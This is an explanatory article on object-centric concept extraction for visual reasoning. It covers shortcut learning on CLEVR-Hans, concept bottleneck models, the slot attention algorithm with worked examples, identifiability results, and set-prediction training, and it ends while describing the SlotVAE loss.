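# Object-centric concept extraction and shortcut learning in visual reasoning

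## Scenes, concepts and shortcuts

In object-centric concept extraction, a computer vision model breaks an image into objects, describes each object by properties a person could name, such as colour or shape, and classifies the image from those descriptions alone. Shortcut learning is the tendency of trained models to reach right answers by rules that nobody intended. When such a rule goes wrong, a person can inspect the object descriptions to help understand why.

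*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) illustrates most of the problem with a small example from its dataset. An image belongs to one class if it shows a large cube and a large cylinder. In every training image of that class, the large cube is also gray, although color is not part of the rule. A model trained on these images might therefore learn to use the cube's color as a shortcut.

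At least two rules fit the training images of this class, in which the large cube is always gray. The intended rule requires a large cube and a large cylinder, and a narrower one requires a large *gray* cube and a large cylinder. Stammer and colleagues designed the other classes so that none of their images satisfies the intended rule, so none satisfies the narrower rule either. The two rules therefore agree on every training image and on any new image generated in the same way, and a score of 100% on held-out images of that kind is equally good evidence for either. Telling them apart requires an image with, for example, a large red cube and a large cylinder. If the large cubes were spread evenly over the eight available colours, the narrower rule would accept only about one in eight of the images that satisfy the intended rule.

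Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a still simpler experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. Three rules fit the training data equally well: the network could use shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use location, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the layout changed. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have taken this shortcut, so the rule a network learns depends on its architecture as well as its training data.

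### Confounders and shortcuts

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reacting to involuntary cues in the questioner's posture and face, and that it failed when it could not see someone who knew the answer.

The best-known machine counterpart also involves horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two classifiers for a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test accuracy. One of them, an older type of model built on so-called Fisher vectors, recognised horses largely by a source tag in the corner, which about a fifth of the horse pictures carried and which had gone unnoticed. Cutting the tag out weakened the prediction;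 pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari turned "car" into "horse". The other classifier, a neural network, relied on the horse and rider and hardly reacted to the loss of the tag. (It had a quirk of its own, though: it recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders.)

The source tag is a *confounder*, a feature that accompanies a label in the training data but is not part of the rule that defines the label. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a confounder and fails once the correlation is gone. Confounders are in the data, and models trained on the same confounded data can differ in whether they learn a shortcut, as the two horse classifiers show.

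Researchers use "confounder" in more than one sense. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, recommends keeping the word for its meaning in causal research, a common cause of two things. Work on CLEVR-Hans, the dataset with the gray cubes, uses it in the looser sense above. The survey's formal definition of a spurious correlation is useful under either usage. A correlation between the label and an input feature is spurious, however strong it is, if the feature isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, as when waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. Others come from how the data was collected, including the gray cube correlation, which the makers of CLEVR-Hans planted on purpose.

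Training usually rewards correct labels regardless of how the model reaches them. If a confounder is easier to learn or less noisy than the intended features, the model therefore tends to rely on it, even when those features are also present. Ordinary evaluation then does not reveal the shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that validation and test images often contain the same correlations as the training images, so average accuracy overstates how well a model will generalise.

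### Why a heatmap is not enough

One remedy is to look at which parts of an image mattered for a prediction, but Stammer and colleagues show that this can miss a shortcut. They trained a network on handwritten digits in which each digit had its own colour, then shuffled or inverted the colours for the test. Accuracy was 100% on the training images and 23% on the test images. A heatmap of a misclassified zero highlighted the pixels of the zero, which is the right object, but did not show that the network was relying on its colour.

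The cube poses the same difficulty because its gray color and its shape occupy the same pixels. A model that follows the intended rule and one that follows the narrow rule should both highlight the cube. Telling them apart requires a representation in which "gray" and "cube" are separate entries.

### The CLEVR scenes

Research on such representations relies heavily on CLEVR, a dataset that Johnson, Li and colleagues (2016) created to test systems that answer questions about images. The name, pronounced "clever", is a homage to the horse Clever Hans. The dataset has 100,000 computer-generated images of simple solids. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, small or large, of shiny "metal" or matte "rubber", in one of eight colours, which makes 96 combinations. A scene holds between three and ten objects.

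A program generates a random list of objects with their attributes and positions, and rendering software turns the list into a picture, varying the lights and camera a little. The shape, size, material, colour and position of every object are therefore known exactly, without manual labelling. This lets researchers plant a correlation such as the gray cube and check what a model extracted against what is in the scene.

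CLEVR's drawback is that its scenes are artificial. Johnson and colleagues themselves warn that accuracy on the dataset is not a goal in itself, because a hand-built system with explicit knowledge of its few solids might do well on it but fail in real-world settings.

### From image to label

Suppose an image from the class above contains three objects. A concept extractor should turn it into something like this:

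| Slot | Size | Colour | Material | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large | gray | metal | cube |
| 2 | small | blue | rubber | sphere |
| 3 | large | red | rubber | cylinder |

An encoder, which is an ordinary image network, first converts the pixels into a grid of feature vectors. Slot attention then gathers that grid into a small number of *slots*, vectors that ideally hold one object each. It does this iteratively, with the slots competing for parts of the image. A slot has no labelled parts, so a further step extracts its attributes and makes them discrete, which yields the rows of the table. These attributes are the *concepts*, properties that several objects share and that a person could name. The *predictor* computes the label from the table.

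Implementations differ mostly in how their components connect. Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel (2026), in *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual*, use slots of typically 128 numbers and a separate small network for each attribute. They select the most probable value for each attribute and pass it to a separate logic program as a statement such as "object 1 is red". Stammer and colleagues instead pass values between 0 and 1 to a neural predictor. This keeps the whole chain differentiable, so a training signal can pass back through all of it.

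Tiwari and colleagues say that separating perception from reasoning makes a system less prone to shortcuts. The gray cube suggests that separation alone is not enough. The entry "gray" in the table is correct, but a predictor trained on confounded tables could learn either rule, just as a network trained on confounded pixels could. Stammer and colleagues found that, even with its tables, their model lost considerable accuracy once the cubes changed colour.

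### Concept bottleneck models

A model that first predicts concepts and then computes the label from those concepts alone is a *concept bottleneck model*. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as

ŷ = f(g(x)),

where g maps the input x to k concept values and f maps those values to the prediction ŷ. The input reaches the prediction by no other route. In one of their applications x is a knee x-ray, the ten concepts are clinical findings such as bone spurs, and ŷ is the severity of arthritis. In the other, 112 attributes such as wing colour serve to identify 200 species of bird. Training requires images with concept labels; afterwards the model supplies the concepts itself.

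This design is attractive because a person can read the model's reasons and change them. A radiologist can check whether the model counted a bone spur. If the spur is actually an artifact of the scan, she can correct that value, and f recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections and found that they improved accuracy substantially. The bottleneck caused little loss of accuracy. On the x-rays it did slightly better than an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.418 grades against 0.441. On the birds it did somewhat worse, misclassifying 19.9% of pictures against 17.5%, and about 24% when the concepts were trained without regard to the final task.

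Overwriting "bone spur" makes sense only if the model's value for it tracks bone spurs. High concept accuracy on held-out images does not guarantee this. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model that learned a spurious correlation can still score well if the held-out set is skewed. The problem with the gray cube can therefore recur in how the model predicts the concepts themselves. Some later designs also loosen the bottleneck on purpose. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one that lets through information the concepts do not capture.

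The original models have one list of concepts for the whole image. This works for a knee or a single bird, but not for a scene with several objects, because the list does not show which concepts belong to the same object. For example, a large gray cube beside a small red sphere gives the same list as a small red cube beside a large gray sphere, since both images contain something large, small, gray, red, cubic and spherical. Slots solve this by giving each object its own list.

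### Scenes as unordered sets

The row numbers in the table above are arbitrary, so the cube could just as well be in slot 3. Ten objects can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and every ordering describes the same scene and should get the same label.

An ordinary feed-forward network that reads the rows end to end has separate weights for each position, so what it learns about a cube in row 1 does not carry over to a cube in row 3. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Set Transformer*, state two requirements for a network that takes sets: its output must stay the same under any reordering of the elements, a property called permutation invariance, and it must accept sets of any size. Feed-forward networks meet neither. The standard construction that meets both is

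net({x₁, …, xₙ}) = ρ(pool({φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ)})).

The function φ processes each object separately, the pooling step combines the results with an operation that ignores order, such as a sum or a maximum, and ρ computes the answer. In the running example, φ can output two numbers per object, one for "is a large cube" and one for "is a large cylinder", each 1 if true and 0 if false. Pooling takes the maximum of each number over all objects, and ρ multiplies the two maxima, which gives 1 exactly when the scene contains both a large cube and a large cylinder. Replacing "large cube" with "large gray cube" inside φ produces the shortcut, which is also permutation invariant, so permutation invariance is necessary here but does not protect against confounders.

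Because φ processes each object separately, information about how objects relate is lost before pooling. The Set Transformer addresses this with attention, a learned weighting of some vectors by their relevance to others. Its first layers update each object's vector using all the others, and reordering the input only reorders their output. A final attention step pools the vectors with learned weights and ignores their order, which makes the whole network permutation invariant. In a toy test, Lee and colleagues had networks find the largest number in a set. The average error was 2.13 with mean pooling, 0.14 with max pooling, and 0.21 with the Set Transformer, which came close to max pooling without having the maximum operation built in. Stammer and colleagues chose it as their predictor because a scene's class does not depend on the order of its objects.

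### Three ways to fail

When such a model gives a wrong label, the fault can lie in three places.

The extractor may separate the objects badly. One slot might cover the cube together with part of a cylinder behind it, or two slots might share the cube between them. The table then has a row for an object that does not exist. The underlying question is how features scattered across an image come together as one thing, which cognitive scientists call the binding problem.

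Even when a model separates objects correctly, its concepts may have the wrong meanings. For instance, a concept labelled "material" might respond to brightness. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that the concepts in trained bottleneck models did not correspond to anything semantically meaningful in the input, which weakens the claim that these models give understandable reasons for their predictions. In some tasks, a model can attach the wrong meanings to its concepts and still predict every label correctly, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

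The table can also be entirely correct while the predictor uses the wrong concept. In the gray cube example, the extractor correctly identifies a large gray cube, but the predictor requires the cube to be gray.

Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by label accuracy, but they can with CLEVR's object lists. They can compare the slots with the known positions and the concepts with the known attributes. They can also give the predictor the true list instead of the extracted one, which Johnson and colleagues describe as giving a system "perfect sight". If the predictor still rejects a large red cube beside a large cylinder, it has learned the wrong rule, and improving the extractor will not fix that.

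## How slot attention separates a scene into objects

Slot attention is the step between the image features and the rows of the table, so badly separated objects originate in this step. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as a module that turns N feature vectors into K slots. All slots have the same format and share the same weights, so any slot can hold any object, whatever its shape or position.

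### The algorithm

The input is a grid of feature vectors x₁, …, x_N, one for each patch of the image. Slot attention ignores the order of its inputs, so the encoder first adds an embedding of each patch's position to its vector. Locatello and colleagues found that the model separated objects much less well without this embedding.

The slots s₁, …, s_K start as random draws from a single Gaussian distribution, whose mean and spread the model learns. The randomness is necessary because two slots that started out identical would receive identical updates and remain identical. Because all slots come from the same distribution, a user can change their number after training, for example from 7 to 11 for more crowded scenes.

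Each round begins by scoring every patch against every slot. Three learned linear maps do the translating: k turns a patch into a *key*, q turns a slot into a *query*, and v turns a patch into a *value*, the content that a slot can take over. The score of patch i for slot j is the dot product of key and query, scaled by the square root of their dimension D:

Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D.

A softmax over the slots then turns the scores of each patch into shares that add up to one:

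Aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ), summing over all slots l.

Next, the module rescales the shares so that each slot's weights add up to one over the patches, and uses them to average the values:

Wᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ / Σₗ Aₗⱼ, summing over all patches l,

uⱼ = Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ v(xᵢ).

Finally, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network with learned gates that set how much of an old value to keep, combines the slot with its average:

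sⱼ ← GRU(sⱼ, uⱼ).

Another small network usually refines the result. The new slots produce new queries, and the round repeats. Locatello and colleagues trained with three rounds. After the first round, a slot's attention still covered parts of several objects, but from the second round on it mostly settled on one. More rounds at test time generally helped, especially in crowded scenes.

### One round with two slots

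Suppose an image has three patches. Patches 1 and 2 show the gray cube, and patch 3 shows the red cylinder. Slot 1 happens to match the cube and slot 2 the cylinder. The three patches' scores for slots 1 and 2, in that order, are (2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2).

| | Patch 1 (cube) | Patch 2 (cube) | Patch 3 (cylinder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for slot 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Score for slot 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
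| Share of slot 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Share of slot 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Weight in slot 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Weight in slot 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 |

The shares add up to one in each column, and the final weights add up to one in each row, apart from rounding. Slot 1's average is therefore 94% cube. Slot 2's average is only 79% cylinder because a small share of each cube patch also goes to that slot.

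The rescaling matters because objects differ in size. With a plain sum, a slot that held many patches would receive a much larger update than one that held few. Locatello and colleagues found that averaging instead made training more stable and clearly improved results.

### Why the slots divide the image

Ordinary attention takes the softmax over the patches instead of the slots, so each slot distributes its attention independently of the others.

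In the round above, ordinary attention would give the same final weights, because the two slots already prefer different objects by equal margins. The weights differ when both slots prefer the same object, which can easily happen after a random start.

Suppose slot 1 scores the two cube patches 2 and the cylinder patch 0, while slot 2 scores them 1 and 0. With ordinary attention, slot 1 puts 94% of its weight on the cube and slot 2 puts 84% there, so the cylinder almost disappears from the representation. With a softmax over the slots, each cube patch gives 0.73 of its weight to slot 1 and 0.27 to slot 2, while the cylinder patch is split equally because both slots score it 0. After each slot's weights are rescaled to sum to 1, slot 2 has 48% of its weight on the cylinder, even though it gave that patch its lowest score. Slot 2 moves towards the cylinder because most of the weight from the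 cube patches went to slot 1.

The shift grows with repetition. The table below shows three rounds of both rules in a simplified version without learned parts, where the weighted average becomes the new slot. The cube patches have the feature vector (2, 0), the cylinder patch has (0, 2), and the slots start at (1, 0) and (0.5, 0).

| Round | Softmax over slots: slot 1 on cube | Softmax over slots: slot 2 on cylinder | Softmax over patches: slot 1 on cube | Softmax over patches: slot 2 on cylinder |
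|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Under ordinary attention, which applies the softmax over the patches, both slots end up describing the cube, and nothing forces either one to account for the cylinder. With a softmax over the slots, each patch's attention weights must sum to one across the slots, so the cylinder's patches are always assigned somewhere. Locatello and colleagues found that switching the softmax to the patches also significantly worsened performance in trained models.

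The stripped-down version is close to soft k-means, a clustering method that assigns each point to several cluster centres in proportion to their closeness and then moves each centre to the average of its points. How much the learned parts add seems to depend on the features. On CLEVR6, the CLEVR scenes with at most six objects, Locatello and colleagues removed the learned maps and the GRU, and the segmentation score fell from 98.8 to 75.5 out of 100. Joy, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics*, made a similar reduction on photographs, using features from a large pretrained network, and lost very little performance. This may be because pretrained features already place patches of the same object close together, so simple clustering works well. The two experiments used different scores, so the comparison is only rough.

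### Training by reconstruction

The maps k, q and v are learned, originally by training the model to reconstruct its input image. An encoder with slot attention compresses the image into slots, a decoder rebuilds the image from them, and the loss is the squared difference between the input and the reconstruction.

Locatello and colleagues used a *spatial broadcast decoder*, which processes each slot separately. It copies the slot to every position of a grid, adds position embeddings and runs a convolutional network over the result. The output is a full-size colour image x̂ₖ and a mask for each slot k. A softmax over the slots turns the masks into weights mₖ that add up to one at every pixel, and the reconstruction is the weighted sum

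x̂ = Σₖ mₖ ⊙ x̂ₖ, with loss ‖x − x̂‖²,

where ⊙ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Nothing in this loss refers to objects. A model that cut each image into vertical stripes and rebuilt it perfectly would score just as well as one that found the cube.

When slot attention separates a scene into objects, it does so because objects are a compact way to divide the scene. Each slot has limited capacity, and the decoder must reconstruct the slot's region from that slot alone. The pixels of a cube are easy to describe together because they share a colour, a material and a shape. A region with half a cube and half a cylinder requires a description of two things that vary independently from scene to scene. Locatello and colleagues state that slot attention has no notion of objects as such, and could equally well cluster colours or regions if the task rewarded that.

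On Tetrominoes, a dataset of simple block shapes, one of five slot attention training runs cut the images into stripes. The failure was easy to spot because that run's reconstruction error was much higher than the others', and Locatello and colleagues left the run out of the reported average.

"Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention" scored the masks with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which checks whether pairs of pixels that belong together in the true segmentation also belong together in the predicted one. A score of 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. As is customary, the paper counted only pixels on objects, a variant called *foreground ARI*. Slot attention scored 98.8 on CLEVR6, level with IODINE, an earlier and much slower model. A baseline that replaced slot attention with an ordinary feed-forward network scored 60.4.

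Colour was not essential on these scenes, since a model trained on greyscale CLEVR6 still scored 98.5. But on a dataset of white shapes on black, the score was only 69.4, compared with 91.3 for the coloured version.

Slot attention also works when the training signal is a list of object properties rather than reconstruction. A model trained this way on the full CLEVR scenes, without masks, produced attention maps with an ARI of 78.

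### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

Slot attention trained to reconstruct pixels fails on more realistic images. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (Seitzer, Horn and colleagues, 2022) tested it on MOVi-C, a set of rendered scenes with realistic scanned objects in front of detailed backgrounds. It scored 43.8 on foreground ARI, the same as cutting every image into the same regular blocks regardless of content.

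One explanation is that a model can reduce pixel error quickly by matching low-level properties such as colour statistics. These properties largely coincide with objects in CLEVR, but a real dog has patches of different colours, and part of it may match the carpet.

Their model, DINOSAUR, keeps slot attention and changes what the decoder has to rebuild. A network pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels, turns the image into patch features h. The decoder tries to reproduce those features from the slots z:

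loss = ‖Decoder(z) − h‖².

DINO features vary little within an object even where its colours vary a lot, so grouping patches by object is again the efficient way to reconstruct them. DINOSAUR raised foreground ARI on MOVi-C to 68.6. On MOVi-E, which has 11 to 23 objects per scene, it scored 65.1, compared with 45.0 for slot attention with pixel reconstruction.

Pretrained features help the model because of their role as the reconstruction target, not because they provide a better encoder. Seitzer and colleagues tested the two separately. With a pretrained encoder and pixel reconstruction, the model produced stripes. When it reconstructed features instead, an encoder trained from scratch did about as well as a pretrained one. Features from three other pretraining methods gave results similar to DINO's on photographs.

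It is harder to tell how much the DINO features alone had already separated the objects. On MOVi-C, plain k-means on these features scored 48.9 on foreground ARI, far below DINOSAUR, but its *mean best overlap* (mBO) was 38.5, close to DINOSAUR's 39.1. mBO pairs each true object with the predicted mask that fits it best and averages their overlap, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. On the more crowded MOVi-E, DINOSAUR was well ahead on both scores.

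The decoder also affects what counts as one object. Seitzer and colleagues compared a small network that decodes each slot separately with a Transformer that reconstructs the features one after another using all the slots. The Transformer reconstructed the features more accurately and produced tighter masks, but it tended to put related things, such as two people, into one slot. The simpler decoder was better at separating individual objects, which makes it more useful for building a table with one row per object, even though it had a lower mBO on photographs.

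According to *FORLA* (2025), a later slot attention model, recent work on the kind of images it targets relies entirely on large pretrained models and reconstructs feature maps. Other variants change the decoder. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (Akan, 2025) uses a pretrained diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, and reports state-of-the-art segmentation.

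### Segmentation scores on photographs

Joy and colleagues recently compared grouping methods on Pascal VOC, a standard collection of photographs. Each method grouped the same 196 DINO patch features per image into six slots and was trained with the DINOSAUR set-up. The scores below, on a scale of 0 to 100, are for the masks that the grouping step itself produced.

| Grouping method | Foreground ARI | mBO, individual objects |
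|---|---|---|
| Slot attention | 18.6 | 38.3 |
| Slot attention without learned parts | 15.5 | 37.4 |
| Soft k-means | 22.2 | 33.5 |
| k-means | 25.9 | 30.5 |
| Slot attention without learned parts, sum instead of average | 49.9 | 19.2 |

An mBO of 38 means that even the best-fitting mask overlaps the average object rather poorly. Part of the reason is the masks' low resolution of 14 × 14 patches. The scores are no better than those Seitzer and colleagues reported on the same dataset in 2022, which were 39.5 with the simple decoder and 44.0 with the Transformer. But Joy and colleagues wanted to explain slot attention rather than improve it, so their figures are a baseline, not the best that current models can do.

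The last row shows how misleading foreground ARI can be. In that variant, most slots shrink to nothing and a few cover the whole image, yet it has by far the highest foreground ARI. The score ignores the background, so it doesn't penalize a slot that covers an object and everything around it. Many Pascal VOC photographs also show only one large object, and a single slot covering the entire image would group the foreground perfectly in those.

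Poor masks can still be useful. In *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (Li, Chapin and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm had to pick up a cube and move it to a target. The arm succeeded in 55.0% of attempts with slots from a frozen model pretrained on photographs, compared with 32.6% with a single DINO feature vector per camera. The rest of the system was the same.

### Where the separation breaks

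Researchers have to choose the number of slots in advance. On CLEVR, the exact number hardly matters as long as there are enough. Locatello and colleagues found that extra slots stayed empty and that a rough upper bound on the number of objects was sufficient. The choice matters more for photographs. Images in COCO, another standard dataset, often contain dozens of objects, and Seitzer and colleagues used seven slots, so some objects had to share a slot. With too many slots, the model splits objects into parts. Seitzer and colleagues found that a fixed number was often wrong for a given image, partly because there is no single right answer. A car, for example, can be one object or a body with four wheels.

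*MetaSlot* (2025) tries to remove the fixed number of slots. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) keeps that number as a maximum and adds an "objectness" variable for each slot, which determines whether the slot holds a real object.

Splits and merges affect the label differently. If two slots share the large gray cube, the table may list it twice. The hand-built predictor in the first section takes a maximum over the rows, so it would still find a large cube and a large cylinder, but a rule that counted cubes would fail. If one slot holds both the cube and the cylinder, their attributes must share one row, so at least one of the two required objects is missing from the table.

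Small objects are the hardest to separate. On KITTI, a set of street scenes filmed from a car, DINOSAUR captured the large cars in front but grouped small, distant objects with the houses behind them. Its foreground ARI was 70.3 but its mBO was only 19.4, because large objects dominate foreground ARI, while mBO counts every object equally. DINOSAUR also missed many objects on COCO. It located at least one object in 67% of the photographs, but on average only 31% of the objects in each. An object counted as located if a box around its predicted mask overlapped the true box by half or more.

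The random starting values also affect the result. Locatello and colleagues report that some starting values needed more rounds than others to separate the same kind of scene, and that crowded scenes with many overlapping objects remained difficult. A single image also gives a slot no information about an object that is fully hidden. When Li and colleagues had the robot stack one cube on another, it failed to grasp the cube in 72% of attempts, which they attribute to the arm blocking the camera's view. This is their interpretation, since the automatic classification behind the 72% used only the arm's movements and no images.

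The background is a further complication because slot attention has no special place for it. On CLEVR6, models usually spread the uniform background evenly over all slots, and Locatello and colleagues saw no harm to the separation of objects. In one experiment with eleven slots, one training run out of five gave the background its own slot instead. In realistic images, the background is too varied to spread evenly. In one of the robot scenes, one slot covered 122 of the 196 patches, mostly table. A concept extractor that described this slot like any other would add a row for an object that doesn't exist. Akan's model keeps the background out of the object slots by storing it, along with style, in a separate vector.

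### What identifiability theory guarantees

All this evidence is empirical, and a model that separates one dataset well might fail on the next. *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) examines when a model is guaranteed to recover the true objects without labels.

They assume that each scene has K true slots z₁, …, z_K, which hold the properties of its objects, and that a function f renders the slots as an image x = f(z). The function has to be smooth and invertible, so the image must contain all the information in the slots. Two further conditions define an object.

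The first is *compositionality*, which means that each pixel depends on at most one slot. If Iₖ(z) is the set of pixels that change when slot k changes slightly, then Iₖ(z) and Iⱼ(z) must share no pixels whenever k ≠ j.

The second is *irreducibility*, which prevents one slot from holding two unrelated things. Take the pixels of one object and divide them into any two parts, S₁ and S₂. Let J be the matrix of derivatives that records how each pixel responds to small changes in the slots, and J_S its rows for the pixels in S. Irreducibility requires

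rank(J_{S₁∪S₂}) < rank(J_{S₁}) + rank(J_{S₂}).

The rank is the number of independent quantities needed to render a set of pixels. The inequality means that the two parts share information, as the two halves of a cube share its colour. If a slot held a cube and an unrelated sphere, separating the cube's pixels from the sphere's would give equality, so the slot would count as two objects.

Under these conditions, Brady and colleagues prove that a model recovers the true slots if it is smooth and invertible and its inverse, which acts as the decoder, is compositional. Each inferred slot then contains exactly one true slot, though the slots may be in a different order and an invertible function may have transformed their contents.

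The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the model maps pixels from two objects to the same slot. If that slot stored everything needed to render those pixels, the remaining capacity would be too small for the rest of the scene, and the model would not be invertible. If it stored less, some pixel would depend on several slots, and the decoder would not be compositional.

The theorem allows objects to be correlated, even strongly, which matters for confounded data, but it requires every combination of properties to be possible. The gray cube data don't meet this requirement, since a large red cube never appears with a large cylinder in training. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) proves that, under additional assumptions, certain autoencoders also identify the slots for combinations missing from the training data.

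Real images satisfy the assumptions only approximately. A shiny metal cube reflects the sphere next to it, so some of its pixels depend on two objects. An object completely hidden behind another doesn't appear in the image, which breaks invertibility. The usual decoders don't fully meet the assumptions either, because the softmax over their masks never gives a slot a weight of exactly zero. The theorem also doesn't show that training will find a model that meets the conditions. However, Brady and colleagues found that existing models recovered the true slots better the more nearly invertible and compositional they were.

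Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only the division into objects. The function that re-encodes a slot's contents may mix colour, size and shape in any invertible way, so a slot can contain only the gray cube without any of its numbers representing "gray". *LINSLOT* (Gandhi, Giri and colleagues, 2026) proves a separate result about recovering attributes that takes the slots as given.

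## Training slots to name attributes from labels

Slot attention can put the gray cube in its own slot, but none of that slot's numbers has to stand for "gray". The most direct remedy is to train with labels that list the objects in each training image and their attributes. Stammer and colleagues did this in the first experiments on CLEVR-Hans, using *set prediction*, a method that Locatello and colleagues had presented together with slot attention.

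### From slot to attributes

A small network with one hidden layer takes each slot as input and outputs a row of numbers between 0 and 1. For CLEVR, a row has 19 entries: three for shape, two for size, two for material, eight for colour, three for position, and one for presence, the probability that the slot holds an object. The labels have the same format, so the label for a gray object has a 1 in the entry for gray and a 0 in the other seven colour entries (one-hot encoding). All slots share this network, so a cube gets the same description whichever slot holds it.

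The model has ten slots, but most CLEVR scenes have fewer than ten objects. Locatello and colleagues therefore pad each scene's list of objects with empty objects, whose entries are all 0, so that every slot has a target.

### Matching slots to objects

Training requires a way to match slots with labelled objects. The slots have no fixed order but the list of labels does, so always comparing slot 1 with the first object would penalise correct descriptions that are in a different order from the labels.

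The solution is to compare every slot with every object and choose the pairing with the lowest total cost. Suppose a scene contains a gray cube and a red cylinder, and each slot outputs two numbers. The first should be 1 for gray and 0 for red, and the second should be 1 for cube and 0 for cylinder. The cost of matching a slot to an object is half the sum of the squared differences between the slot's outputs and the object's correct values, so slot 1 in the table below has a cost of ½(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.16 for the cube.

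| | Output | Cost for gray cube (1, 1) | Cost for red cylinder (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Slot 2 | (1.0, 0.4) | 0.18 | 0.58 |

The lowest entry, 0.16, pairs slot 1 with the cube. That leaves the cylinder for slot 2, and the total is 0.16 + 0.58 = 0.74. The opposite pairing has a lower total, 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54, so it is chosen even though slot 1's output is closer to the cube.

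With ten slots there are millions of pairings. The *Hungarian algorithm*, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the one with the lowest total without trying them all. Every pairing uses exactly one entry from each row and each column, so subtracting a number from a whole row or column lowers every total equally and leaves the best pairing unchanged. In the example, subtracting 0.16 from the first row and 0.18 from the second leaves (0, 0.20) and (0, 0.40). Subtracting 0.20 from the cylinder column then leaves (0, 0) and (0, 0.20). Pairing slot 1 with the cylinder and slot 2 with the cube now gives a total of zero, and no pairing can have a lower total because no entry is negative. In larger tables the zeros may not form a complete pairing at first, so the algorithm keeps adjusting rows and columns until they do.

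The loss is the cost of the best pairing:

L = min over π of Σₖ ℓ(ŷₖ, y_π(k)),

where ŷₖ is the output for slot k and π assigns a different object to each slot. For ℓ, Locatello and colleagues use the Huber loss, which is ½d² for a difference d of less than 1 and grows linearly beyond that. Since all outputs and labels lie between 0 and 1, it amounts to half the squared error. In the example, training would push slot 1 towards "red cylinder" and slot 2 towards "gray cube". The error signal passes back through the small network into slot attention and the encoder, so the labels also influence how the model divides the image.

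### Accuracy with full labels

This method reached an average precision of 94.3% in 2020, using object lists for all 70,000 CLEVR training images. *Average precision* ranks the predicted objects by their presence score and measures how many of them are correct and how many of the true objects the model finds. A prediction counted as correct only if it got the shape, size, material and colour right. The best earlier method, Deep Set Prediction Networks, scored 85.2%.

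The model was much worse at predicting where the objects were. Coordinates in these scenes run from −3 to 3. The score fell to 86.7% when a prediction also had to lie within a distance of 1 from the true object, to 56.0% when the limit was 0.5, and to 10.8% when it was 0.25. Position errors matter for a rule such as "a cube in front of a sphere", but hardly at all for "a large cube and a large cylinder".

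The model made more errors in crowded scenes, where extra rounds of slot attention again helped. In one scene with ten objects, it labelled a small purple sphere green after two rounds, cyan after three and purple after four.

Stammer and colleagues trained this extractor for 2,000 passes through the original CLEVR images before using it on CLEVR-Hans. CLEVR assigns attributes at random, so the training data had no correlation between "gray" and "large cube" for the extractor to learn. Their design allows any value between 0 and 1 in the table, but in the experiments they kept only the most probable shape, size and colour for each object. The predictor therefore received a definite "gray" rather than, say, 0.8 for gray and 0.2 for brown.

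### SlotVAE and the value of a few labels

Outside rendered scenes, a person usually has to write the object lists, so recent work has tried to reduce the number of labels needed. Some methods need no concept labels and learn either from class labels combined with a logic program or by clustering the slots' contents. A compromise is to label a small share of the images and use the rest unlabeled.

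Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, combine slot attention with a *variational autoencoder* (VAE). The encoder of a VAE outputs a mean and a variance for each number instead of a fixed value. The decoder receives a random draw from that distribution and has to rebuild the image from it. Their model, SlotVAE, divides each slot's representation into *blocks*, one per attribute:

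z = [position ‖ presence ‖ shape ‖ colour ‖ size ‖ material],

where ‖ means that the blocks stand side by side. Separate small networks fill the blocks, and others read an attribute value from each one. The loss has five terms:

L = L_recon + β L_KL + δ L_sup + λ L_coord + γ L_presence.

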